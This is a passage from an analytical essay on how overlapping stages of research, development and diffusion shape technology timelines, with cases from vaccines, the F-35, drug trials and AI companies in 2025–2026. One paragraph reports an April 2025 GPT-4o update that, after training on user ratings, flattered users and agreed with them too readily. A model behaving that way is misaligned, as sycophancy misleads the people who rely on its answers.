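| Production set-up | 4 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| Diffusion | 12 | 11 | 23 | none |

The total is 23 years, which is 30 minus the seven years of overlap. In general, when stages run in a row and each overlaps only the next, the total time is the sum of their lengths minus the sum of the overlaps.

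A gap between stages, such as when low rubber prices held back synthetic rubber between the wars, counts as a negative overlap. If such a gap left five idle years between development and production set-up, the total would be 30 − 3 + 5 − 2 = 30 years. This equals the sum of the stages only because the gap cancels the other two overlaps. A forecaster who compared the sum with the real total would wrongly conclude that the stages had followed one another without gaps or overlaps.

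The rule fails when a stage overlaps stages other than the ones next to it, which is common because engineers keep improving products after the first sale. Suppose development runs on to year 15 and nothing else changes. Diffusion still ends in year 23, but the stage lengths now add up to 34 years and the overlaps between neighbours add up to nine, so the rule gives 25 years instead of 23. It fails to subtract the two years in which development and diffusion overlapped after production set-up had finished. A historian who has all the dates can avoid the error by subtracting the first date from the last, but then the stage lengths aren't needed.

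### The critical path

In that example, four more years of development didn't change the total because nobody was waiting for development to finish. To account for this, project planners look for the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another. The project takes at least as long as that chain.

Suppose a company spends three years designing a medical implant. It then needs four years to build a factory, as well as a six-year trial in patients followed by a one-year regulatory review. It can build the factory during the trial, but it can't sell the implant until it has both the factory and the regulator's approval. Design and construction take seven years, while design, trial and review take ten, so the implant goes on sale after ten years, although the four steps add up to 14.

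If the builders finish the factory in one year instead of four, the implant doesn't go on sale any sooner. Cutting the trial from six years to four saves two years. Cutting it to one year saves only three years, because the company then has to wait for the factory.

A more cautious company might not start building the factory until the regulator had approved the implant, and would need all 14 years. Both companies have the same stage lengths, so a forecaster can't tell from those lengths alone which total to expect. Some waits are unavoidable, since nobody can test an implant before designing it. Others depend on how much money a company will risk on a factory for an implant that may not be approved.

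### When a stage has to be repeated

Suppose a team spends *c* years designing and testing something, and the attempt fails with probability *p*. After a failure, the team starts over with the same chance of failing. Call the expected total time *T*. The first attempt takes *c* years. With probability *p* it fails, and the team can then expect to need another *T* years. So *T* = *c* + *pT*, which gives *T* = *c*/(1 − *p*).

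| Chance that a pass fails | Expected number of passes | Expected time at two years a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 years |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 years |

When failure is likely, the expected time is very sensitive to the chance of failure. If a forecaster is unsure whether that chance is 0.8 or 0.9, the expected time could be 10 years or 20. Luck also makes a large difference. When the chance of failure is 0.8, one team in five succeeds in the first two years, while about one in nine is still trying after 20.

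Total time also depends on how far back a failure sends the team. Suppose research takes three years, design two and a trial one, and half of all trials fail. A single pass takes six years. If a failed trial sends the team back to design, the expected total is nine years, because the team goes through design and trial twice on average. If it sends the team back to research, the expected total is twelve years.

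Stage lengths from past projects usually include the repeats. If earlier teams took ten years to develop a product, that figure covers all the passes they needed, and a forecaster who multiplied it by five would count the repeats twice. The formula is more useful when something changes the length of a pass or the chance of failure, because the old average no longer applies.

Suppose a product needs five passes, each with a year of design and a year of field trials, for a total of ten years. A new tool that makes design ten times faster would cut each pass to 1.1 years and the total to 5.5. Even instant design would leave five years of trials, so getting below five years requires fewer passes or faster trials. With the new tool, three passes would take 3.3 years, and five passes with six-month trials would take three years.

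Faster design could also reduce the number of passes if the team used the time it saved to prepare several designs for each pass. Suppose each design has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. A team that tests five at once has a 67% chance that at least one works, so it can expect to need about 1.5 passes instead of five, or about 1.6 years at 1.1 years a pass. This is close to the best case, because five designs from the same team may share the same mistake. Someone also has to pay for five trials in each pass instead of one.

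Better theory can also reduce the number of passes. Kline and Rosenberg wrote that development accounted for about two thirds of American spending on research and development, and that it would cost much less if engineers could use science to determine directly which design was best. In the formula, reducing the chance of failure from 0.8 to 0.6 saves as much time as halving the length of each pass.

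### The false summit

The formula assumes someone knows the chance of failure. In new fields, people often don't even know what problems they will have to solve. Kline and Rosenberg called this the "false summit" effect, after climbers who reach what looked like the top of a mountain and find it was a shoulder hiding more of the climb. A team thinks solving problem A will finish the job, then finds problem B behind it, and C behind B.

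The same arithmetic describes this case. Suppose each problem takes two years to solve and there is an 80% chance that another one lies behind it. The expected total is again ten years. But a team that knows only about its current problem will honestly report that it is two years from finishing. If new problems keep appearing, it will give the same estimate two, four and six years later, even if its engineers solve every problem on schedule.

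Kline and Rosenberg thought good innovators were optimists almost by definition, and so tended to underestimate how many problems were left. They blamed the false summit for many conflicts between innovators and their managers or investors. They also warned against planning a radical project in detail at the start, because the first design is often hopelessly wrong and a detailed plan commits money and staff to it. People may then keep to the wrong approach because they have already spent so much on it, and finish later than if they had planned less. Kline and Rosenberg advised setting goals, a rough schedule and a budget, and putting off expensive commitments. They did not object to detailed plans for changing the colour of a car's paint, where there is almost nothing to learn.

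A forecaster who doesn't know how hard a problem is should become more pessimistic as failures accumulate. Suppose each pass takes two years and the chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. The expected time is four years in the easier case and ten in the harder one, so the initial estimate is seven. Three failures in a row are about four times as likely in the harder case (0.512 against 0.125), so after six years of failure there is about an 80% chance that the problem is the harder one. The forecaster should then expect to wait almost nine more years, up from the original seven. But engineers also learn from their failures, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, and either effect may be larger.

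### What an early start costs

Overlap and repetition are connected because people who start a stage early may have to redo some of it. Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, studied this at a German luxury carmaker. One of the researchers spent four months there, following ten engineering decisions about a new car's climate control system. The team interviewed about 40 engineers and managers, most more than once.

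The engineers often couldn't wait for final information. Someone who needed the car's weight might be told it would be around 3,000 pounds, when the final figure would be something like 3,126. One executive compared the problem to planning a kitchen while the architect is still drawing the house. A planner who waits for the walls to go up loses the early start, but one who works from the first sketches will probably have to plan the kitchen twice. He complained that his planners expected the same floor plans as before, only six months sooner, and didn't realise that early plans were less reliable.

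Terwiesch and colleagues describe two ways to handle early information. Engineers can work from the current best guess and redo the work if the guess changes, which makes sense when waiting is expensive and rework is cheap. Or they can prepare for a range of possible values, which makes sense when they can develop several alternatives cheaply. Both create extra work. Earlier studies they cite found that rework could take up to half of a company's engineering capacity and a third of its development budget. If half of all engineering hours go on rework, the project needs twice as many hours as it would have with perfect information.

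The subtraction rule works only with the lengths that stages have when they overlap. Suppose development would take six years if it began after research had finished. If engineers start three years early and have to redo a year's work, development takes seven years, so the early start saves two years instead of three. A forecaster who combines stage lengths from companies that waited for research to finish with overlaps from companies that started early will predict too short a lag.

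An early start does not necessarily delay a project, even when the early work goes badly. If everything the engineers did in those three years turns out useless, they can throw it away and start again when research ends, and the company will have lost money but no time. The early start delays the project only if the work is hard to undo or if it took people away from something on the critical path.

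How much time an early start saves therefore depends on how soon the earlier work settles and how much damage a late change does. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, used these two factors to work out which kinds of overlap suit which pairs of activities, and applied their model to pagers and car doors. They argued against the usual advice to overlap as much as possible, because careless overlap can raise costs and make the product worse. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* gives the example of a mould. Even if a toolmaker makes it exactly to specification, it has to be altered or replaced if the designers then change the product. If the product's outer dimensions settle early, the toolmaker can safely start before the rest of the design is complete. If they may change until the last month, it is better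 to wait, or to begin with something cheaper to alter.

In the computer model in *Simulation of the New Product Development Process for Performance Improvement*, more interaction between departments helped only up to a point. Beyond that, there was a trade-off between finishing sooner and using fewer person-days of work, whether or not the stages overlapped.

### Do projects that overlap finish sooner?

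Japanese carmakers made overlap famous, but cars are a mature product, and overlap might not work as well for a new one. Kathleen Eisenhardt and Behnam Tabrizi tested this in 1995 by surveying 36 computer companies about one major and one minor project at each. According to AcaWiki's *Accelerating adaptive processes*, a summary of their paper, they compared two strategies. Companies using the compression strategy treat development as a series of predictable steps and try to speed them up, partly by overlapping them. Companies using the experiential strategy build more prototypes and get customers' reactions earlier.

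Eisenhardt and Tabrizi found that compression was associated with fast development only in mature parts of the industry. Projects with many design iterations, extensive testing and frequent milestones developed products faster. More iterations can save time if each one is short enough. Ten passes of two months take 20 months, whereas three passes of a year take 36. Frequent testing may also uncover problems sooner. However, the companies in the study had chosen their own methods, and those that could afford many prototypes may have had other advantages.

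Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, used a larger sample of 140 completed projects from several electronics industries. They noted that very few studies of particular industries had shown statistically that overlap speeds up projects. In their data, overlap helped more when the project team could resolve uncertainty early. This fits the kitchen planner's problem and also Eisenhardt and Tabrizi's result, since a company making its fifth similar product will usually settle the design sooner than one making its first.

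A study of 29 internet software projects by MacCormack and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. According to AcaWiki's *Developing products on "Internet time"*, they argued that companies in uncertain, fast-changing markets should overlap stages heavily and build prototypes early, and they found that more flexible projects performed better. This is probably because software is easy to change. A programmer who started too early can rewrite the code in a few days, while a toolmaker may have to order more steel. Heavy overlap can therefore work under great uncertainty if mistakes are easy to correct. The 29 projects also combined overlap with early prototypes, so the study can't show how much the overlap contributed by itself.

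All three studies measured how long companies took to develop individual products, and none covers the decades from a scientific discovery to wide use. They do suggest, though, that saving time by overlapping stages is hardest with the most uncertain technologies, unless people can test and change them cheaply. Those are also the technologies for which forecasters most want an estimate.

### Vaccines made before the trials ended

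Companies developed the first COVID-19 vaccines faster than any previous vaccine. In the United States, trials in people had begun by the end of March 2020. On May 15 the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to produce 300 million doses and have the first ready by January 2021. The first members of the American public received a vaccine on December 14, and by the end of the year the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the companies' work with normal vaccine development.

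Normally, a company makes only small amounts of a vaccine during the trials, partly to show regulators that its manufacturing process works. It doesn't produce millions of doses until it knows it can sell them. Under Operation Warp Speed, companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, in some cases with the government bearing the financial risk. By January 2021, five of the six companies in the programme had started commercial-scale manufacturing but only two had permission for emergency use, so at least three were making a vaccine they might have had to throw away.

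The companies overlapped other steps too. Some ran animal studies during human trials, and some combined trial phases or ran them concurrently. The government also backed several types of vaccine at once, each provoking an immune response in a different way, so a flaw in one type would not necessarily affect the others. All of them might still have failed if the virus had been unusually hard to vaccinate against.

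But no company overlapped every stage. GAO found that all of them gathered early safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting trials with thousands. They needed the data to learn what side effects the vaccine had at increasing doses. Skipping this step would have exposed thousands of people to any danger that a few dozen volunteers could have revealed, and money couldn't undo an injury the way it could cover the loss of wasted vaccine.

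Regulators also waited until researchers had followed participants for about two months after vaccination. More money could not have shortened that wait. A larger trial lets researchers count enough infections to measure protection sooner, but following twice as many people for one month doesn't show what happens to them in the second month. Regulators could have shortened the wait only by accepting less evidence about delayed side effects.

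By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million that the two companies with authorised vaccines had agreed to supply by the end of March. Now that the trials had succeeded, manufacturing was on the critical path. Companies were short of factories and trained staff, and one plant waited four to twelve weeks for materials that, before the pandemic, had usually been ready to ship within a week. The companies probably saved months by starting large-scale production before authorisation in December, but faster trials would have saved little more unless someone had also expanded production.

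Overlap was only one reason for the speed. Some companies used data from earlier vaccines of the same type, so part of the necessary research was complete before the pandemic began. A lag measured from January 2020 excludes this research. Governments also wanted the result badly enough to pay for work that an ordinary company would have delayed, as they had with penicillin in the Second World War.

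### Fighters built before the tests ended

The American F-35 fighter also went into production before its tests were complete, with worse results. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, published in 2006, criticised a plan to produce 424 aircraft for more than $49 billion by 2013, when the Defense Department expected to finish initial operational testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not the Right JSF Answer* reported that low-rate production was about to start with nearly all of a seven-year flight test programme still to come. GAO recommended slower production so that testing could catch up, but the department disagreed.

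F-35 development finished in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Production had started in 2006, so the two stages overlapped for about 18 years instead of the planned seven or so. Applying the subtraction rule to those 18 years gives the correct total time. But the overlap did not save 18 years, because most of the additional overlap came from development running late while production continued.

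The longer testing took, the more aircraft there were to correct. In 2018 the Defense Department planned to leave some critical faults unresolved until after its decision on full-rate production, then expected in October 2019. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), officials thought it reasonable to fix some of them during production, but GAO warned that the rework could raise costs. In 2022 the department was still buying up to 152 aircraft a year, and Defense One (2022) quoted GAO's warning that each aircraft built before the end of operational testing added to the risk of expensive retrofits. Vaccine makers could discard a bad batch, but the department was very unlikely to scrap a fighter over one faulty component, so finding a fault a year later could mean up to 152 more aircraft to repair.

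GAO identified "high levels of concurrency", the defence industry's term for overlap, and a lack of adequate knowledge as the major causes of the programme's growing costs and delays. The estimated cost of acquiring the aircraft rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in 2023. Officials attributed part of that increase to upgrades that weren't in the original plan, so overlap can't explain all of it. GAO advises the programme to copy leading companies, which go through design, validation and production repeatedly and test digital models before they build anything. This should make each pass shorter and lead to fewer failures in expensive hardware.

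Starting production before development ended also had an advantage. By September 2025 the F-35 programme had delivered more than 1,100 aircraft to the American armed forces and foreign buyers, and the Defense Department was using its own for a wide range of missions. If production had waited for development to end in 2024, few or no aircraft would have been delivered by then. But development might have ended much sooner if engineers had been able to settle the design first, and nobody can know by how much. The F-35's lag was short if measured to the first delivery, but very long if measured to a finished design.

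The two programmes differed most in how much their tests could change the design. A large vaccine trial mainly showed whether a particular vaccine worked, so within months the companies knew whether the doses made during the trial were usable or worthless. F-35 tests kept showing that parts of the design had to change, so aircraft already built still had value but needed further work. In the terms of Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney's model, the vaccine's design settled early, while the aircraft's settled late and was expensive to alter.

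Some steps in the F-35 programme couldn't overlap. The programme had to build a few aircraft before it could begin flight tests. The Defense Department also needed a simulator to finish operational testing, and problems with the simulator delayed the decision on full-rate production. According to GAO, the programme reached that decision only in March 2024, after its final simulated tests.

A later upgrade to the F-35's computers caused a similar wait. The factory continued building aircraft while engineers tested the new hardware and software, but the armed forces couldn't use the new aircraft until the software was ready. In spring 2024, new aircraft went straight into storage, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. All 110 aircraft that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, delivered that year were late, by an average of 238 days.

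## How far do research, product development and use overlap in AI?

An AI company can change a product that people already use far more cheaply than Lockheed Martin can change a fighter. It installs a new model on its servers, and customers have it the next time they log in. The company so has little reason to finish its research before it starts selling, and in 2025 and 2026 the largest AI companies did research, developed products and served customers at the same time. But companies that use AI to find drugs still have to test each drug on patients before they can sell it.

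### Kline and Rosenberg's paths inside an AI company

AI companies use all five kinds of path in the chain-linked model. The central chain, from a possible market through design to sale, is the easiest to see. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) covers more than 20 announcements from the ChatGPT maker's developer conference on September 29, 2026, including a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese news report on the event, the model came close to the company's GPT-6 Astra in intelligence at a fifth of the price. A cheaper model had an obvious market. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the results of the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey, in which about 20% of respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Enos saw the same kind of improvement in oil refining, where costs kept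 falling long after the first plant opened.

User feedback reaches AI companies in at least two ways, the simpler of which is a feature request. At the conference, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people had posted thousands of requests on Twitter over the past year and that the company tried to read them all. He then showed three that it had met, all for its coding agent, Codex: a Linux version, projects that span several folders, and access from a phone. Engineers could add these features without changing the underlying model.

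The other way is to train the model on what users think of its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said the ratings had weakened another training signal that had limited the flattery. The episode fits Kline and Rosenberg's account of feedback, including the part that managers dislike, because training on users' ratings made the product worse and the engineers had to go back a step.

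Sometimes a problem with a product calls for research. Most language models store a record of all the text in a conversation and use the whole record to produce each new word. The record grows with the text, so long documents and agents that work for hours are expensive to run. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) presented a design that replaces the growing record with a fixed-size summary in three of every four layers of the model. This cuts the memory needed for the record by up to 75% and, with a million tokens (word fragments) of text, produces output up to six times as fast. Like the engineer with the carburettor, the researchers knew what the product had to do but needed new knowledge to make it work cheaply.

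New methods can also make new products possible. The main new product at OpenAI's conference was "dots", an assistant that works around the clock. 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) describes it as running on GPT-6 Astra, with its own cloud computer and browser. Nobody would want such an assistant if it made a serious mistake every few minutes, so OpenAI needed a good enough model first. But dots also uses the same agent software as Codex, an older product, so the company had already done some of the design work. Because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in detail, outsiders can't tell how much of the model's improvement came from a new method and how much from more computing power.

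The remaining path runs from products back to research, as when Pasteur used the microscope. By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. An AI company's product is therefore also one of its research tools. Unlike nylon, which DuPont's chemists couldn't use to find a better polymer, a better AI model helps the company's engineers build the next one.

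### An algorithm whose main ideas came from a model

Researchers outside the AI companies use the same instrument. In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) settled a question in computer science that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total length or cost that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that will join a group of towns. An algorithm runs in linear time if its work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a linear-time method that relied on random choices, but their best method without random choices took slightly longer, by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build.

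The new algorithm closes that small gap, so it matters much more to theorists than to cable companies. Theorists had tried hard to close it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife, also a theorist, spent about two years on the problem. He quotes Khanna and colleagues, who write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

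Two days later another group posted *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. They cited the spanning-tree paper and acknowledged help from 6.2 Astra and an earlier Astra model with some of the proofs and the writing. They also released files for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The citation shows how little time now passes between one AI-assisted paper and the next, though it doesn't show that the group needed the spanning-tree result.

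Khanna and colleagues got ideas from their instrument and had to check them, whereas Pasteur's microscope showed him microbes and he had to work out what they did. Checking a proof costs little compared with testing an aircraft or a drug, and an error in a proof doesn't lead to a product recall. This is probably one reason why mathematics and theoretical computer science were among the first sciences to change.

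The case also complicates the classification of activities into stages. Khanna and colleagues' work was basic research in algorithms, but it was also diffusion of AI, since three more users had found a new use for a product already on sale. Similarly, nearly a third of the respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said that their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the software itself with coding agents. Building software this way is both diffusion of AI and development of the new software. A historian can still assign these activities to stages, but must first specify which technology the stages belong to.

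### From published method to released product

AI researchers usually post dated papers online, and companies announce their releases, so the time between the two looks easy to measure. Du posted the paper on Kimi Linear on October 30, 2025, and the team released trained models with it for anyone to download, so the lag from publication to release was zero.

But Kimi Linear extends an earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, which other researchers had published in December 2024. Measured from that date, the lag is about eleven months. Both methods use a version of the delta rule, which corrects a stored value in proportion to its error. Engineers published that rule in 1960, which would make the lag 65 years. Enos had the same trouble choosing a starting point for the Burton process.

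Other methods took longer to go from research to use. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a way to train a system by having people say which of two examples of its behaviour they preferred. In January 2022 OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its paying developers, and that November it launched ChatGPT, which relied on the same method.

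An AI method can be released well before many people use it. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Users had to choose it from a menu, and nearly a year later hardly anyone was doing so, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which automatically selected when to use thinking, and this change to the product's design caused use of thinking models to rise dramatically.

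| Method | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | Paper, October 2025 | Models to download, October 2025 | none |
| Gated DeltaNet | Paper, December 2024 | Kimi Linear models, October 2025 | about 11 months |
| Thinking before answering | First OpenAI release, September 2024 | Automatic use in GPT-5, August 2025 | about 11 months |
| Training on human comparisons | Paper, June 2017 | Default models for OpenAI's developers, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |

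Four rows are too few to establish a typical lag, and all of them concern methods that succeeded. The lag of zero for Kimi Linear is also misleading, because the team must have designed the method and trained the models before it published anything. An AI company can publish before a release, on the same day, afterwards or never, so a lag measured from publication can be negative. It would be better to measure from the date the researchers first got the method to work, but companies rarely disclose it.

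### Use spreads while the methods change

OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, less than three and a half years after it launched ChatGPT, CTV News reported. By the conference at the end of September it had 1.2 billion, a third more. The company kept replacing its best model as use spread. When it gave the 900 million figure, it credited GPT-5.4 with record use by business customers. By September it was selling GPT-6 Astra, and by November Khanna and colleagues were using 6.2 Astra. A new version number doesn't prove that the methods changed, but neither research nor development had stopped when diffusion began.

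The extent of diffusion is harder to establish because surveys differ in their respondents and questions. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, asked American workers whether they used AI for their jobs at least once a month. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reported weekly use from a study by the polling company Gallup and two other organisations. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, gave Gallup's own figures for daily use. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, described a tracker that also estimates how many working hours involve AI. McKinsey asked its respondents whether AI had affected their organisation's operating profit.

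| Source | People covered | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Anyone, anywhere | Use of OpenAI's products in a week | 1.2 billion people |
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | US workers | Use for work at least monthly | 45% |
| Chalfant, October 2026 | US employees | Use at least weekly | 28% |
| Kemp, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | Use at work daily | 16% |
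| Nordqvist, May 2026 | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | Share of all working hours | 6.3% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | Survey respondents in 97 countries | Any effect on operating profit | 37% |

OpenAI's number is the largest partly because it includes students, retired people and anyone who used the product even once that week. It measures how many people the company reaches, not how much they use the product. The figures for American workers fall as the question becomes stricter, and the share of hours is lower still.

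That share is easier to interpret per user. The tracker found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. If those users work average hours, they use AI for about 14% of their working time, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The tracker put the time saved at 2.2% of all working hours, an average of about two hours a week per user. But Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% of workers who save eight hours a week or more account for over half of all the hours saved.

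In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. If an employee finishes a report two hours early, the company earns more only if it gets something useful from those two hours or pays for fewer of them. The cost of the AI also offsets some of the gain. The 37% figure is based on opinion, since respondents didn't measure what their companies would have earned without AI, as the investor Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*.

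Estimates of AI use depend as much on which companies are surveyed as on what they are asked. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of American businesses, found 19.8% using it during a two-week period ending in early May. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas most businesses are small. The payments company Ramp reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September, but a firm can pay for a subscription that nobody uses, or rely on free tools.

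In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, which he tracks with surveys, and later changes in work and organisation, which he tracks with economic indicators. By these measures, early adoption of AI has been very fast, but the later changes have barely started. Only about 6% of respondents to a McKinsey survey attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Their organisations differed from the others partly because they had redesigned how they worked instead of adding AI to existing routines. AI companies have begun to help customers make such changes themselves. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on recommendations for applying pesticide.

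Gross and colleagues define widespread commercialisation as reaching 20% of peak use. AI may have passed this threshold by weekly users but not by working hours. If OpenAI's weekly users never exceed six billion, the current 1.2 billion is at least 20% of the peak. ChatGPT would then have passed the threshold within four years of its launch, compared with a median of 18 years from market introduction in Gross and colleagues' sample. But if AI's share of American working hours, now 6.3%, eventually exceeds 31.5%, widespread commercialisation by that measure is still to come.

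### A drug and a trade show

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has moved at a very different speed. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine found it with AI and, on September 9, 2026, gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

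AI appears to have shortened the discovery step a great deal. Insilico says its scientists took about 18 months to go from looking for a biological target to choosing a compound, which they did in early 2021. The company then followed the usual sequence, testing the compound on animals, then on healthy volunteers, then on 71 patients for twelve weeks. A trial that small and short could justify a larger one, but it couldn't establish that the drug was safe and effective. Phase 3 began five and a half years after the company chose the compound.

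If approval comes on schedule, the drug will have spent about nine years in testing and review after 18 months of discovery. If discovery would have taken four years without AI, the saving is two and a half years out of about thirteen, or roughly a fifth. Even if an AI system had produced the compound overnight, the company would have saved only another 18 months. Further large savings have to come from the trials, which are on the critical path. They take a long time because the disease progresses slowly and researchers have to follow patients long enough to see whether the drug slows it.

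AI could also shorten the process by choosing better compounds. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and each failure sends a company back to an earlier step, so a higher success rate would save more time than faster discovery. One drug reaching Phase 3 isn't enough evidence that the rate has risen. Insilico could also overlap some steps, as vaccine makers did in 2020, but governments helped pay for that work because of the pandemic, and nobody has offered to pay for rentosertib's factory in advance.

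There is less evidence from factories. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Manufacturing Redux* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described visiting a large manufacturing technology show in Chicago that September. Almost every stand advertised AI, though one exhibitor told him that this was more marketing than deep use. The real uses he found included cameras that guide robotic arms, software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, and programs that write bids and invoices. He saw few humanoid robots and little use of language models. These are one visitor's impressions, and factories may use tools that nobody exhibits. Still, one small company told him that it left the automation of product design to ChatGPT and concentrated on preparing the designs for manufacture. If that is common, AI is spreading fastest through the manufacturing work that people do at a computer.

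### Where the three claims hold

Work on AI software can, with some effort, be classified as research, product development or use. Designing a new attention mechanism, adding a Linux version of a product and teaching a farmer to use an AI recommendation are plainly different activities, even when one company does all three in the same week. Classifying work is difficult only when people use AI to do research or write software, because the same work is then use of one technology and research or development of another.

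The linear model's claim that research comes before product development and use is true of a single AI method, but not of AI as a whole. Researchers had to devise training on human comparisons before OpenAI could sell a model trained that way. But OpenAI's research into better models takes place after earlier models have gone on sale, and depends partly on those models for money, user ratings and code. It is therefore not useful for a forecaster to ask whether AI as a whole is in the research stage or the diffusion stage.

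Research, product development and use overlap so much in AI that adding their lengths together greatly overstates the total time. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. OpenAI began selling access to a large model of this kind in June 2020, and mass use began with ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2026 that makes nine and a half years of research, six and a half of product development and four of mass use. These add up to 20 years, but only nine and a half have passed, and none of the three activities has finished.

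All three claims hold fairly well for a new drug, whether or not AI found it. Regulators define the phases of testing, a company normally needs results from one phase before it can start the next, and the dates are on record. Someone forecasting when rentosertib will reach patients can reasonably add up the time for the remaining trial, the regulator's review and any wait between them, and then allow for the chance that the drug fails. Adding up stages becomes less reliable after approval, because doctors may adopt the drug slowly while further trials continue.

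Physical work without a regulator falls between the two. A manufacturer can try a new maintenance program on one machine and remove it the next day, but it can't rebuild a production line every time a better model comes out. The schedule depends on how long a test takes and how hard a mistake is to undo, so the same company can be on both schedules. Insilico's staff could have started using a new language model to draft trial documents on the day of its release, while the drug described in those documents waits until 2029 or 2030.

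## What do overlapping stages imply for AI timelines?

Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to reshape the economy, and many people conclude that AI will take decades too. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past technologies of this importance took decades to go from invention to large economic effects.
2. AI has to pass through the same stages.
3. Nobody can shorten those stages much or make them overlap much.
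4. Therefore the transformative effects of AI are decades away.

The third premise looks the weakest, because AI companies already do research, develop products and serve customers at the same time. But a process can take decades even if all its stages overlap, and the best-known argument for slow change relies on this point.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's slow loop

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made that case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They divide the process into four stages: inventing new AI methods, building products with them, early adoption, and deeper changes to organisations, customs and laws. In slides on the essay, Narayanan gave an example of each stage and a way to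 measure it. The table adds the main speed limits that he and Kapoor describe.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Costly errors, and know-how that organisations never wrote down | Trials of how much the product helps professionals |
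| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reforms that many people have to agree on | Economic indicators |

Their main example of a limit on products is the self-driving car. Engineers improve the software, which lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and that driving produces better data for improving the software again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved through a similar loop in a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of driving beyond the last.

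Suppose a company lets its cars drive ten times as far in each round as in the one before, and each round takes three years. Getting from a thousand miles to a billion takes six rounds, or 18 years. If the cars spend most of that time on the road, being able to rewrite the software overnight would save very little time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of diffusion is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners found that switching to electricity didn't make their factories much more efficient. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries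 had to find it by experiment.

Factory electrification took 40 years even though its stages overlapped almost completely. Power stations kept improving while factories adopted electricity, and each factory's experiments were both innovation and diffusion.

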